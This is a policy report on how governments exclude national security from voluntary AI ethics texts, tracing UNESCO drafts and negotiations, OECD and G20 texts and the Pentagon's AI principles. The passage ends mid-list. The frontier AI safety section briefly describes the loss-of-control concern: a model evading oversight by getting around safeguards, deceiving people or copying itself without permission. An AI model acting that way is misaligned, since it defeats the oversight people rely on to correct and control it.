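# National Security Carve-outs in Voluntary AI Ethics Agreements

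## What governments sign and how they keep national security outside it

A national security carve-out is any means by which a state keeps military, intelligence or sovereignty matters outside a commitment it has endorsed. Since 2019, governments have agreed to a series of international texts on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. Nearly all of these texts are voluntary, and almost every one excludes national security in some way, though it is often hard to see how.

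In November 2021, for example, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Paragraph 26 includes the sentence "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The news agency Inter Press Service pointed out in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* that the 193 member states included countries known for using AI in this way, often against minorities and dissidents. Nobody named those countries at the presentation of the text, though UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" in reaching it.

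A government can adopt the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which says AI systems should not be used for mass surveillance, and still keep its surveillance cameras. Under its opening clause, states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis" and in conformity with their own constitutional practice. Paragraph 11 allows limits on human rights that have a lawful basis and are reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Paragraph 26, which contains the statement on mass surveillance, does not define the term, so a ministry can describe its own programme as targeted policing.

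### The main texts

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, came first. In May 2019 its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. A month later in Osaka, the leaders of the G20, the group of the largest economies, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD revised the text in 2023 and 2024. Among the changes was a provision that people be able to override or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's Recommendation reached a much larger group of states, including China and Russia. The only treaty among the main texts is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in Vilnius.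 In *The AI Convention*, the trade publication SecurityWeek called the treaty's intent laudable but complained of "the usual exclusions and exemptions".

From 2023, governments also issued declarations at a series of summits on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both the United States and China supported the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Leaders and ministers agreed separate texts in Seoul the next year, which appear together in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In February 2025, the AI Action Summit in Paris issued its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which 61 countries and regional blocs signed, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington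 think tank CSIS.

Three more texts date from 2026. The New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsers when it came out in February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92. In September a smaller group of leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which 21 countries had backed by the time of Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026).

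| Year | Text and body | Endorsers | Legal status | On defence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | AI Recommendation, OECD | 38 members, plus non-members that adhere | Non-binding | Silent | OECD |
| 2019 | AI Principles, G20 | G20 leaders | Non-binding | Silent, like the OECD text behind them | OECD |
| 2021 | Recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO | 193 member states | Non-binding | No exclusion in the scope section; life and death decisions "as a rule" stay with humans | UNESCO |
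| 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Non-binding | Silent | UK government |
| 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement, AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | Non-binding | Silent; key passages cover only "commercially or publicly available" models | Australian government |
| 2024 | Framework Convention on AI, Council of Europe | Council of Europe members and other signatories | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Article 3 leaves national defence outside | Council of Europe |
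| February 2025 | Paris statement, AI Action Summit | 61 countries and blocs, without the US and UK | Non-binding | Civil uses only | AI Action Summit, CSIS |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration, AI Impact Summit | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Non-binding | Silent | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 countries and the European Commission | Non-binding | Silent | President of the Republic of Finland, Stanciuc |
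| November 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 governments and 9 companies | Non-binding | Silent | Dutch government |

### Soft law, endorsement and reservations

Every international text in the table except the convention is soft law, meaning that it states expectations without creating legal obligations. Endorsement is a government's political support for such a text, whether given by signing, joining a consensus or adding its name to a list afterwards. The OECD calls governments that endorse a text "adherents". It describes its Recommendations as political commitments and expects that adherents "will do their best to implement them".

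Governments have political reasons to exclude national security from agreements that don't legally bind them. Once a government endorses a text, opposition parties, journalists and allied governments can quote it. The wording can also spread to other texts. The G20 took up the OECD's principles within weeks, and an awkward sentence that a foreign ministry accepts in a voluntary agreement may reappear years later in a binding statute or treaty.

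Treaty law gives states a formal tool for this problem, the reservation. When a state signs or ratifies a treaty, it can state that a provision will not apply to it or will apply in a changed form. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, other parties can object to a reservation, a treaty can forbid reservations altogether, and no state may make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a valid reservation exempts a state from a provision, that state cannot hold the other parties to it.

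Non-binding texts have no reservations in this sense, because they contain no legal obligation for a state to exclude. Diplomats use the word loosely for objections they raise in negotiation, but these are usually recorded concerns. The secretariat notes the objection in the report of the meeting, and the meeting then adopts the text by consensus anyway. A recorded concern has no legal effect, so the disputed paragraph applies to the objecting state as it does to every other state. However, the record is evidence of what the government believed it was agreeing to, and the government can cite it when somebody later accuses it of breaking its word.

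### Five kinds of carve-out

Governments keep national security outside AI texts in five ways:

- Scope exclusion: the text itself states that it does not apply to defence or national security. The Paris statement of February 2025 opens with a note that it "relates to civil applications and use of AI only".
- Silence on defence: the drafters leave the subject out. The OECD principles contain no mention of armed forces or intelligence services.
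- Deferral clause: the text leaves its application to national law or to each state's choice. Under the Bletchley Declaration, countries' approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".
- Recorded concern: one state objects and the text passes regardless. A delegation tells a drafting meeting that a paragraph on surveillance touches its national security, the report notes the objection, and the paragraph goes through unchanged.
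- Refusal to sign: a state stays out of the whole text. The United Kingdom did so in Paris in February 2025.

A scope exclusion, silence on national security or a deferral clause covers every endorsing government, including those that never asked for it, while a recorded concern or a refusal covers only the government that makes it and is publicly attributed to that government. A state that wants freedom of action without attention therefore has good reason to push for general wording early in the drafting. A reader who looks only for named objections will miss most of the carve-outs.

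Silence is the hardest of the five to interpret. On a plain reading, the OECD's definition of "AI actors" includes any organisation that deploys or operates AI, so one could argue that the principles already cover defence ministries and armies. Governments have not tended to read silence that way. The AI Action Summit text from Paris, for example, treats the silence of earlier summit texts as a scope exclusion. Its opening note describes its limit to civil uses as "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but neither the Bletchley Declaration (2023) nor the Seoul texts (2024) contain such a limit. The Seoul texts come closest, with a reference to "commercially or publicly available" systems.

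Deferral clauses can contain very little detail. Endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration promise to build shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in its few pages. Neither expression mentions security, but a government can rely on both to keep its security services outside the agreement.

Refusing to sign can serve the same purpose as a carve-out, although a state that refuses has endorsed nothing from which to exempt national security. Whether it does depends on the motive. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the statement in Paris, while the German broadcaster DW (2025) reported that China supported it. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times, as quoted by CSIS, that the statement did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". This appears to be a complaint that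 security had too small a place in a text whose drafters had already set military uses aside. The American objections were different. CSIS cites reported unease about multilateralism and the language of inclusivity, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. Only the British refusal clearly concerns national security, and even that one does not show a government protecting its own programmes from scrutiny.

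### Why AI falls under national security doctrine

A national security doctrine is a state's official account of the threats it faces and the powers, forces and technologies it will use against them. Some governments publish it as a single strategy paper, while others spread it across defence white papers, statutes and ministers' speeches, and usually keep some of it secret.

AI enters these doctrines because it is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence applications. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer repair them or an intelligence service exploit them. Face recognition unlocks phones and also identifies people in crowds. UNESCO plainly knew this, since it lists "security and policing" and "dual use" among the ethical issues that AI raises.

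Security doctrine also covers the danger of others using AI. In Seoul the ministers recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. For states, they affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the existing weapons conventions, in accordance with each state's obligations, but did not address what states' own armed forces might do with such a model. Another security concern is control over data and infrastructure. Paragraph 46 of UNESCO's Recommendation confirms that states can regulate data generated in or passing through their territories, subject to international law. This power can be used for ordinary data protection in one country and as the legal basis for a security service's work in another.

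Dual use makes every carve-out hard to draw, because an exclusion for military or security purposes depends on how a system is used, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. An agreement can cover a system when a hospital runs it but not when an army does, even though the developer, training and flaws are the same.

### What frontier AI safety covers

The summit declarations deal with a narrower set of problems than the ethics texts do. Governments use the term "frontier AI safety" mainly to mean addressing misuse and loss of human control through testing and incident reporting. Misuse is when somebody deliberately uses a very capable model to cause serious harm; the Bletchley signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Seoul ministers described loss of control as a model's capability or propensity to evade oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving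 people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Testing is meant to find such capabilities before they do damage, preferably with evaluators from outside the company. Incident reporting means that companies and governments tell one another when something goes wrong, and the signatories of the November 2026 Dutch government text recognise the value of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". A model that deceives its operators is as dangerous in a classified facility as in a commercial data centre, so a carve-out here may matter for safety as well as for rights.

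### Three views of the carve-outs

Some people argue that defence needs its own rules and that a carve-out sends military questions to a better forum. On this view, a text written with hiring software and school admissions in mind gives little guidance to a commander who must decide whether a target is lawful. International humanitarian law, the binding law of armed conflict, already applies to weapons and attacks whether or not they involve AI, and governments can negotiate more specific rules among people who understand the subject.

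Others hold that each state must judge its own security. They argue that no outside body has the intelligence to assess a threat or takes the blame for a wrong guess, and that openness about some systems would defeat their purpose. They also argue that the largest military powers would refuse to sign without carve-outs, and that a text on civilian AI with nearly every state behind it is more useful than a complete text signed by a few dozen small states. People often confuse this view with the call for separate defence rules, but the two conflict. Supporters of separate rules want states to accept some outside limit on military AI, and a state that insists on being the only judge of its security can refuse those rules for the same reason.

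Critics argue that the carve-outs leave the commitments with little substance. The uses of AI most likely to kill people or put a whole population under surveillance are those by armies, intelligence services and police. If these uses are exempt, governments have promised restraint mostly where it is easy, while gaining a reputation for responsibility.

Evidence can bear on all four questions that divide these views. One is what signatories do after they sign. If governments did not change their practices after adopting UNESCO's sentence on mass surveillance, that would support the critics, although those governments might have behaved worse without the text, which is difficult to measure. Another is whether agreements on military AI cover what the ethics agreements leave out. The case for separate rules depends almost entirely on this, because a better forum is no use if governments agree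 to nothing there.

It also matters whether carve-outs pass from voluntary texts into binding law. Defenders can justify a gap in a first, non-binding agreement as a compromise needed to get started. That defense is weaker if the same gap reappears in a treaty, as it does in Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention. Carve-outs may also weaken commitments on frontier AI safety. If testing and incident reporting don't cover the security services, the governments that sign may have no shared way of learning about a dangerous failure there.

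## What the UNESCO, OECD and G20 negotiation records show

Drafts and meeting reports sometimes show whether governments asked for an agreement's carve-outs or never discussed the subject, which readers cannot tell from the finished text. UNESCO has released several drafts of its Recommendation and a detailed report of the meeting where governments negotiated it. The OECD and the G20 have released much less.

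### How UNESCO wrote its text

In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, ordered a recommendation on AI ethics. In a recommendation, according to UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, the Conference sets out "principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to act on them. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts, who finished a first version by May. A public consultation that summer drew more than 50,000 comments. The experts revised their text, and in September UNESCO sent it to governments, which had until the end of the year to reply in writing.

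Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments. The secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, worked these into the draft in January and February 2021, and in March it sent governments the new draft with UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation* (2021). The written comments are probably the most important gap in the record. If UNESCO has published a compilation of them, it is not easy to find, so it is hard to check which governments asked for which changes at this stage.

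Governments then negotiated online in two sessions, in late April and late June 2021, with three weeks of informal consultations in between. The fullest account is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021; rapporteur Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia). Delegates got through only a small part of the text in the first session, so most of the bargaining took place in the informal consultations, where they spent more than 40 hours over 12 days on more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The consultations could not make decisions, but the June session approved most paragraphs as proposed there.

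The report has limits as evidence. Geingos named states mainly when they had pressed a proposal or wanted their view on record, and otherwise wrote of "some" or "a few" Member States. The report also omits amendments that delegates withdrew after finding no support. Russia asked for its position to be recorded on seven points and Iran on six, one of them jointly. The other requests came from the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco. The report never mentions China by name. A government that is content with a text, or that got its way earlier through written comments, has no need to object in the meeting, so the number of recorded concerns is a poor measure of who shaped the result.

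### Disputes over sovereignty

The broadest carve-out in the text came from Russia, which proposed adding "on a voluntary basis" to the sentence that asks member states to apply the provisions. Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but the meeting accepted the words. GPD, a London organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, followed the talks. Its August 2021 paper, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, reported that many states had also stressed during the negotiations that the instrument was entirely voluntary.

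The concession also helped delegations that wanted a strong text. In discussing the next paragraph, on the role of businesses and other stakeholders, delegates reached a consensus against weakening it much. They argued that the text was non-binding and that the previous paragraph now included the words "voluntary basis". Russia still asked Geingos to note a "reservation" about difficulties it might have implementing certain parts. Despite the name, this only recorded a concern and did not change the text.

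Russia and Iran failed to secure a narrower change, a reference to domestic legislation in paragraph 75, which says that states should promote open data. A large majority refused on the grounds that the Recommendation is non-binding and that "it is understood that the legislation of each country will be respected". The refusal arguably gave the two governments more than their amendment would have, because the amendment covered only open data, while the majority's reasoning applies to every paragraph. A government accused of ignoring the sentence on mass surveillance could quote that reasoning. However, the understanding appears only in a meeting report, and the Recommendation itself asks states to apply its provisions in conformity with international human rights law.

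The same two governments also lost a dispute over human rights. Under paragraph 65, states should take local customs and religious traditions into account, "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". Both governments wanted to delete the reference to precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other delegations regarded the paragraph as a delicate compromise and kept it. This matters for security because a state that accepts the precedence of human rights has a harder time arguing that its own traditions or institutions determine what its police may do with AI.

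Delegates also tightened the general rule on limiting rights. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), sent to governments that September, referred to "trade-offs" between principles, which should take account of proportionality and "legitimate purpose". Paragraph 11 of the final text instead requires limits on rights to have a lawful basis and to be necessary and proportionate. A security service can still invoke this paragraph, but it must prove more than under the earlier wording.

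The other sovereignty question was outside scrutiny. The experts had proposed that UNESCO develop a readiness assessment, which measures how well prepared a country is to carry out the Recommendation, and an ethical impact assessment, which examines how an AI system affects people's rights and society. The September 2020 draft even mentioned a published "comparative index" of national policies.

Russia wanted both tools to be available only "upon request". It also thought the monitoring section put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and called such an extensive section premature. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, followed the agreed procedure and would not reopen the paragraphs for these new amendments. Other delegations pointed out that the informal consultations had already added "interested Member States" to paragraph 49, so that UNESCO would work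 only with governments that wanted its help. UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences told the meeting that the organisation was there to support member states with practical tools and guidance.

Russia therefore lost on procedure, but the approved wording already gave it most of what it wanted. Under that wording, UNESCO can help a government assess itself but cannot insist on examining a police or military system that the government withholds.

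Another change makes it easier for governments to withhold impact assessments. Under the September 2020 draft, assessments by public authorities "should be transparent and open to the public". The approved text adds "where appropriate", and an interior ministry could easily decide that publication was inappropriate. The report does not identify who asked for the addition. But the approved text also added a restriction, telling states to prohibit the use of a system if their self-assessment finds that it would violate human rights obligations.

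### Security as already covered or outside the mandate

Delegates rejected two groups of amendments on security, for reasons that are difficult to reconcile.

"A few" states wanted more references to "peace, security and stability". The meeting declined because paragraph 5, on the aims of the Recommendation, and the section on peaceful societies already covered these subjects. In June one state, which Geingos did not name, tried again, this time in the preamble. The majority replied that the next paragraph already mentioned peace and security.

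Iran and a few others also sought protection against unilateral coercive measures, critics' term for sanctions that a state or group of states imposes without the authority of the UN Security Council. This time the majority replied that sanctions were a legal and security question "beyond the mandate of UNESCO and this Recommendation". Iran obtained the phrase "including through multilateralism" in the preamble, and Geingos noted its concern.

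The first answer treats security as something the Recommendation already covers, and the second treats it as outside UNESCO's mandate. The two could be reconciled if the text deals with peace in general and leaves disputes between particular states to the Security Council. But the second answer is more useful to a defence ministry because of a change to paragraph 1. The September 2020 draft said that it "addresses ethical issues related to AI", while the approved text does so only "to the extent that they are within UNESCO's mandate".

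This clause is the closest thing to a scope exclusion in the Recommendation, but it does not mention defence. The preamble recalls that under its constitution UNESCO seeks to contribute to peace and security, so a critic can argue that military AI is well within the mandate. A government that wants to keep its armed forces outside can reply with the majority's own argument about sanctions. Geingos's report does not record who proposed the clause or why. If a delegation did want a quiet exclusion for defence, this clause would be the likely place for it, but there is no evidence that the drafters had the military in mind.

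Some smaller disputes concerned secrecy:

- Whistle-blowers: delegates kept a reference to protecting them, since some countries might treat whistle-blowers as a threat. Russia and Iran asked Geingos to note that their legislation makes no such distinction, which would leave the provision "meaningless in the national context".
- Source code: under paragraph 39, transparency may require the sharing of code or datasets where there are serious threats to human rights. Singapore warned that, without clear indications of who would receive them, this could compromise cybersecurity as well as privacy and intellectual property.
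- Information for governments: paragraph 38 asks that people be told when an algorithm informs a decision. Iran wanted states to be told too, given their responsibility for national security and stability.
- Privacy: the United Kingdom and Singapore would have preferred the formula in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects people against "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. The word "arbitrary" leaves room for interference that is lawful and justified, such as a warranted wiretap. The two governments may simply have wanted to stay with established wording, however, and the report gives no reason for their preference.

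Of these, only the Iranian proposal on information expressly mentions national security. The others concern powers and secrets that security services have an interest in protecting, and readers could easily infer more from them than the delegates meant.

### How the clauses on weapons and surveillance changed

The drafts are better evidence on weapons and surveillance than the meeting report. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) dates from May 2020, before the public or governments had commented. The September 2020 draft followed the public consultation. The committee of government experts approved UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on 25 June 2021, and the General Conference adopted the same security clauses that November.

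| Subject | May 2020 version | September 2020 draft | Text approved in June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No mention; the development and use of AI "should avoid conflict and violence" | "Weaponization" appears in the list of ethical issues | "Weaponization" is gone; the list includes "security and policing" and "dual use"; "peaceful use" becomes an aim |
| Life and death decisions | No specific clause; AI must never replace ultimate human responsibility | "Final human determination should apply" | The same rule, extended to irreversible decisions; a new sentence keeps such decisions from AI "as a rule" |
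| Mass surveillance | No mention | No mention | AI systems should not be used for it |
| Social scoring | No mention | No mention | AI systems should not be used for it |
| Transparency in law enforcement and security | A higher need than in some other sectors | Examples of high-risk domains | No examples |
| International legal framework | States should consider one | States should develop one | No mention |

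After the public consultation, the experts' September draft included "weaponization" at the end of a list of issues that AI raises. By June 2021, after governments had become involved, the word was gone. The terms that replaced it, "dual use" and "security and policing", cover far more than weapons but are less specific, so an official can discuss dual use at length without mentioning a weapon that selects its own targets. The published documents do not show whether the change came from the written comments, the secretariat's editing or the negotiations.

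The provisions on life and death decisions became broader but more hedged. In the September draft, a single sentence required "final human determination" in scenarios that involve life and death. GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), a comment from April 2021, quotes that sentence and calls it too narrow, so it was still in the draft at that point. Delegates then extended the requirement to decisions with effects that are irreversible or difficult to reverse. They also approved a sentence in paragraph 36 stating that, "as a rule", humans should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems.

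A rule of that kind allows exceptions, but the text does not list them. A navy could claim one for a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a crew can react. Paragraph 26 contains no such qualification, and a critic would quote that paragraph instead. GPD was pleased with the final wording on human control but still found it too weak, because it wanted human oversight wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. GPD does not discuss the battlefield in either of its comments.

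Delegates probably added the sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance between April and June 2021, most likely during the informal consultations, which began with the paragraph that contains it, paragraph 26. Neither 2020 draft includes the sentence. GPD did not mention it among the points it raised in April 2021, and in August it welcomed the sentence as additional language in the final text. In paragraph 72, delegates also gave states the new task of addressing "concerns such as surveillance" when they protect privacy.

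Governments themselves added the strongest sentence on surveillance, so the negotiations were not a steady removal of anything that might embarrass a security service. More surprisingly, nobody asked for a concern about the sentence to go on record. Russia objected to the phrase "gender diversity" and Iran to a reference to internet indicators, but neither is on record as objecting to the sentence against mass surveillance. The sentence may have constrained governments little, because it does not define mass surveillance and the opening clause had become expressly voluntary. Governments also may not have wanted to be the one defending mass surveillance in a published report. Both explanations fit the evidence, and both could be true.

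The passages on transparency became weaker. The May 2020 version listed law enforcement and security among the sectors likely to have "a higher need for transparency and explainability than others". The September draft mentioned them only as examples in brackets, and the approved paragraph refers only to "the nature of application domain". The final text removes all the examples in that paragraph, including education and health care, and delegates generally tried to avoid long lists because they are hard to complete. Whatever the motive, the final text drops the experts' initial position that police and security services owe the public more openness than other users of AI.

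Delegates also cut back references to future law. The September draft included a paragraph requesting that states "develop and implement an international legal framework", mainly to encourage cooperation and help poorer countries, but the approved text omits it. Delegates also removed a phrase about "harmonizing AI-related legal norms", because some saw no mandate for harmonisation and thought a variety of norms might be beneficial. They wrote instead that ethical standards could help in "developing AI-related norms". Russia considered even this premature and asked Geingos to note its reservation. The states that resisted harmonisation were trying to stop a voluntary text from becoming a step towards a binding one, and the same worry arose again in the Council of Europe's treaty talks.

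### No recorded dispute over military use

The report on the negotiations contains no dispute over military AI and does not mention armed forces, weapons or intelligence services. The delegates did argue at length over other matters, such as whether to mention minority languages.

Delegations may still have raised the subject. The committee worked under four criteria proposed by the chair. Amendments had to be of high importance to the countries, deal with substance, preserve the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument, and avoid issues already debated or better addressed elsewhere in the text. An amendment on weapons could have met all four, and a delegation might have submitted one, found no support and withdrawn it without the records showing it. Governments could also have settled the question in their written comments, which would fit the fact that "weaponization" disappeared, but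 this is only a guess.

Alternatively, governments may have seen no need to argue. UN talks on autonomous weapons had been under way in Geneva since 2014, and a diplomat who wanted to restrict or protect such weapons would have concentrated on those talks. UNESCO's delegates came to discuss education, science, culture and communication, the organisation's "central domains" in paragraph 3. If so, defence received little attention because of habit and who attended, and this required no plan by the military powers.

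The record fits the argument that defence belongs in another forum, but does not strongly support it. If delegates had agreed to leave military AI to Geneva, the text or the report would probably include a sentence to that effect, and neither does. The record gives somewhat more support to the view that states insisted on judging their own affairs, as Russia and Iran did repeatedly and in public. However, they mostly defended domestic law, national institutions and control over evaluation, and they presented little of this as a matter of national security.

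### Which powers adopted the UNESCO text

The United States did not adopt UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, together with Israel, so it was not a member when the General Conference voted in November 2021. It did attend the negotiations as one of 49 observers. The only other non-member state among them was the Holy See. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* describes the text as "adopted by all 193 Member States", a common description that people sometimes misread as meaning that every major power adopted it.

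The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, but Israel did not return that year. Because the Recommendation is addressed to "Member States" in general, it was then also addressed to the United States, which had taken no part in adopting it. In July 2025 the US government announced that it would leave again, effective 31 December 2026.

The number 193 also overstates how many governments worked on the text. Forty-eight sent written comments, 70 countries had experts in the informal consultations, and 102 member states were represented at the formal sessions. UNESCO's General Conference adopts a recommendation for the whole membership, without individual states signing it, so a government that paid no attention to the drafting counts as an adopter just as Russia does. Near-universal adoption is therefore weak evidence that 193 governments thought about what paragraph 26 would mean for their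 police.

The UNESCO case is also a poor test of the argument that the largest military powers would refuse to join without carve-outs, because the United States had left UNESCO years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. China and Russia stayed and accepted a text with a sentence against mass surveillance and no express exclusion for defence, though they may have done so only because it was voluntary.

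### The OECD's silence

The United States endorsed the OECD's 2019 Recommendation as a member of the organisation. The text does not mention defence, although its definition of "AI actors" is broad enough to include an army.

The OECD has addressed national security in other agreements, but its AI Recommendation does not draw on them. Its 1980 privacy guidelines, which are also non-binding, allow exceptions for national sovereignty and national security but ask governments to keep these few and make them public. In December 2022, the OECD's members and the European Union adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies, which deals directly with national security and law enforcement. The organisation therefore has a model for a limited security exception and some experience of negotiating about intelligence services.

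Outsiders cannot tell whether a government asked to leave defence out of the OECD Recommendation or whether the subject never came up. An expert group known as AIGO, with more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to scope principles that would foster trust in AI and encourage its adoption. That task suits an economic organisation and does not naturally lead to a discussion of weapons. The OECD published an account of the group's work in November 2019. Government delegates then negotiated the Recommendation in committee and in the Council. OECD committees meet in private and do not normally publish reports that name the delegations behind particular amendments, so there is no counterpart to Geingos's report.

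Neither of the OECD's two revisions added any mention of defence. The first, in November 2023, updated the definition of an AI system. The second, in May 2024, was more substantial and responded largely to the spread of general-purpose and generative AI. It added the provision on overriding or decommissioning a dangerous system, along with language on misuse, false and misleading information, responsible business conduct and the environment.

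The omission of military AI from the 2024 text was probably more deliberate than its omission in 2019. By 2024 many of the same governments had endorsed separate texts on military AI, so they had decided to deal with the subject elsewhere. The new safety provision makes the omission more awkward, because being able to shut down a system that causes undue harm is at least as important for an armed drone as for a chatbot, and the principle is general enough to cover both. The text allows governments to apply the provision to their armed forces but does not require them to.

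### How the G20 took over the OECD principles

The OECD's wording reached China and Russia, which are not OECD members, through the G20. In June 2019, about two weeks after the OECD Council adopted its Recommendation, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their statement. An annex to the UNESCO rapporteur's report describes these principles as "drawn from the OECD's Recommendation".

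The ministers supported the five principles for trustworthy AI but only "took note" of the five recommendations for national policy, a distinction that summaries often miss. "Took note" is a weaker diplomatic formula that commits a government to very little. At the end of the month, the leaders in Osaka welcomed the G20 AI Principles and called them "non-binding". Two years later, Russia obtained much the same assurance at UNESCO with the phrase "on a voluntary basis".

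China and Russia thus accepted principles drafted at the OECD, to which neither belongs, in a text by ministers responsible for trade and digital policy. Defence and security ministries would not normally lead such a meeting, and nothing in the principles required them to, since the G20 had adopted the OECD's wording, which did not address national security. The text also did not mention mass surveillance or provide for assessment by an outside body. This may explain why agreement came so quickly, but that is a guess. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and does not publish records of its negotiations, so we cannot check whether any government asked for changes on security grounds.

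UNESCO's text does not continue this borrowing. The preamble of the September 2020 draft cited the OECD Recommendation and the G20 principles in a long list of earlier work. Delegates moved the list to an annex of the meeting report, mainly because they wanted fewer lists. Iran wanted to delete it, arguing that there was no consensus on what the listed documents contained. As a result, the adopted Recommendation mentions neither the OECD nor the G20. Its clauses on surveillance and on life and death decisions also have no equivalent in the OECD or G20 texts.

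Later G20 declarations have mostly repeated the 2019 commitment. At the Riyadh summit in 2020, the leaders noted examples of national policies for carrying out the principles. In New Delhi in 2023, they reaffirmed the principles and called for appropriate human oversight and a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI that also takes account of risks, including bias and data protection. The passages on AI in these two declarations neither discuss military use nor exclude it.

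## The view that defence should have its own rules

People who think defence needs its own rules want defence ministries, military lawyers and weapons engineers to write the rules for military AI, and civilian bodies to leave the subject alone. They therefore see no failing in the fact that the OECD and G20 texts do not cover military AI, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

Part of their case is that some organisations' members have not authorised them to deal with defence. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its scope, and the OECD exists to work on economic policy. Few delegates to such bodies could estimate how long a ship's crew has to identify an incoming missile. If they wrote a rule about it, defence ministries would have to follow a rule they had played little part in drafting.

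Civilian principles also tend to treat harm as a malfunction. The OECD's principles state that AI systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk, which is sensible for a car but confusing for a missile, since a missile is designed to cause harm. International humanitarian law instead separates lawful from unlawful harm. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and take feasible precautions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US directive on the subject, takes the same approach. It calls for designers to minimise failures, but states that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk" by never firing.

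The need for secrecy is a more practical objection. The same directive requires the department to test weapons against adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, which could include jamming, spoofing and decoys. An enemy who read a published test report would learn which of these work. That is a good reason to withhold test results, but not to leave a duty to test out of an agreement. The Pentagon publishes the duty and withholds the results, and an international agreement could let states do the same.

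Supporters add that armed forces are already bound by law. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom is a party. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of weapons under its own policy. Legislatures, auditors and military courts also oversee how soldiers use their equipment.

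They also expect that a text covering armed forces would lose the countries with the most military AI. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but the US government does not support one. In a 2018 white paper, US officials argued that automated targeting could strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. A government that believes this will probably refuse a ban, but the US might accept milder wording, since the Pentagon has adopted principles for its own forces that resemble the OECD's.

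### The Pentagon's principles and its directive on weapons

Governments have negotiated several multilateral texts on military AI, including those of the REAIM summits, but the national and NATO rules came earlier and the American ones are more detailed. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, proposed five principles. It expected AI to affect every corner of the department and considered a competitive advantage in it essential to national security, so its case for ethics was also a case for military strength. The secretary of defense adopted the principles in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* presents them as five adjectives:

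- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology and how to operate it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
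- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

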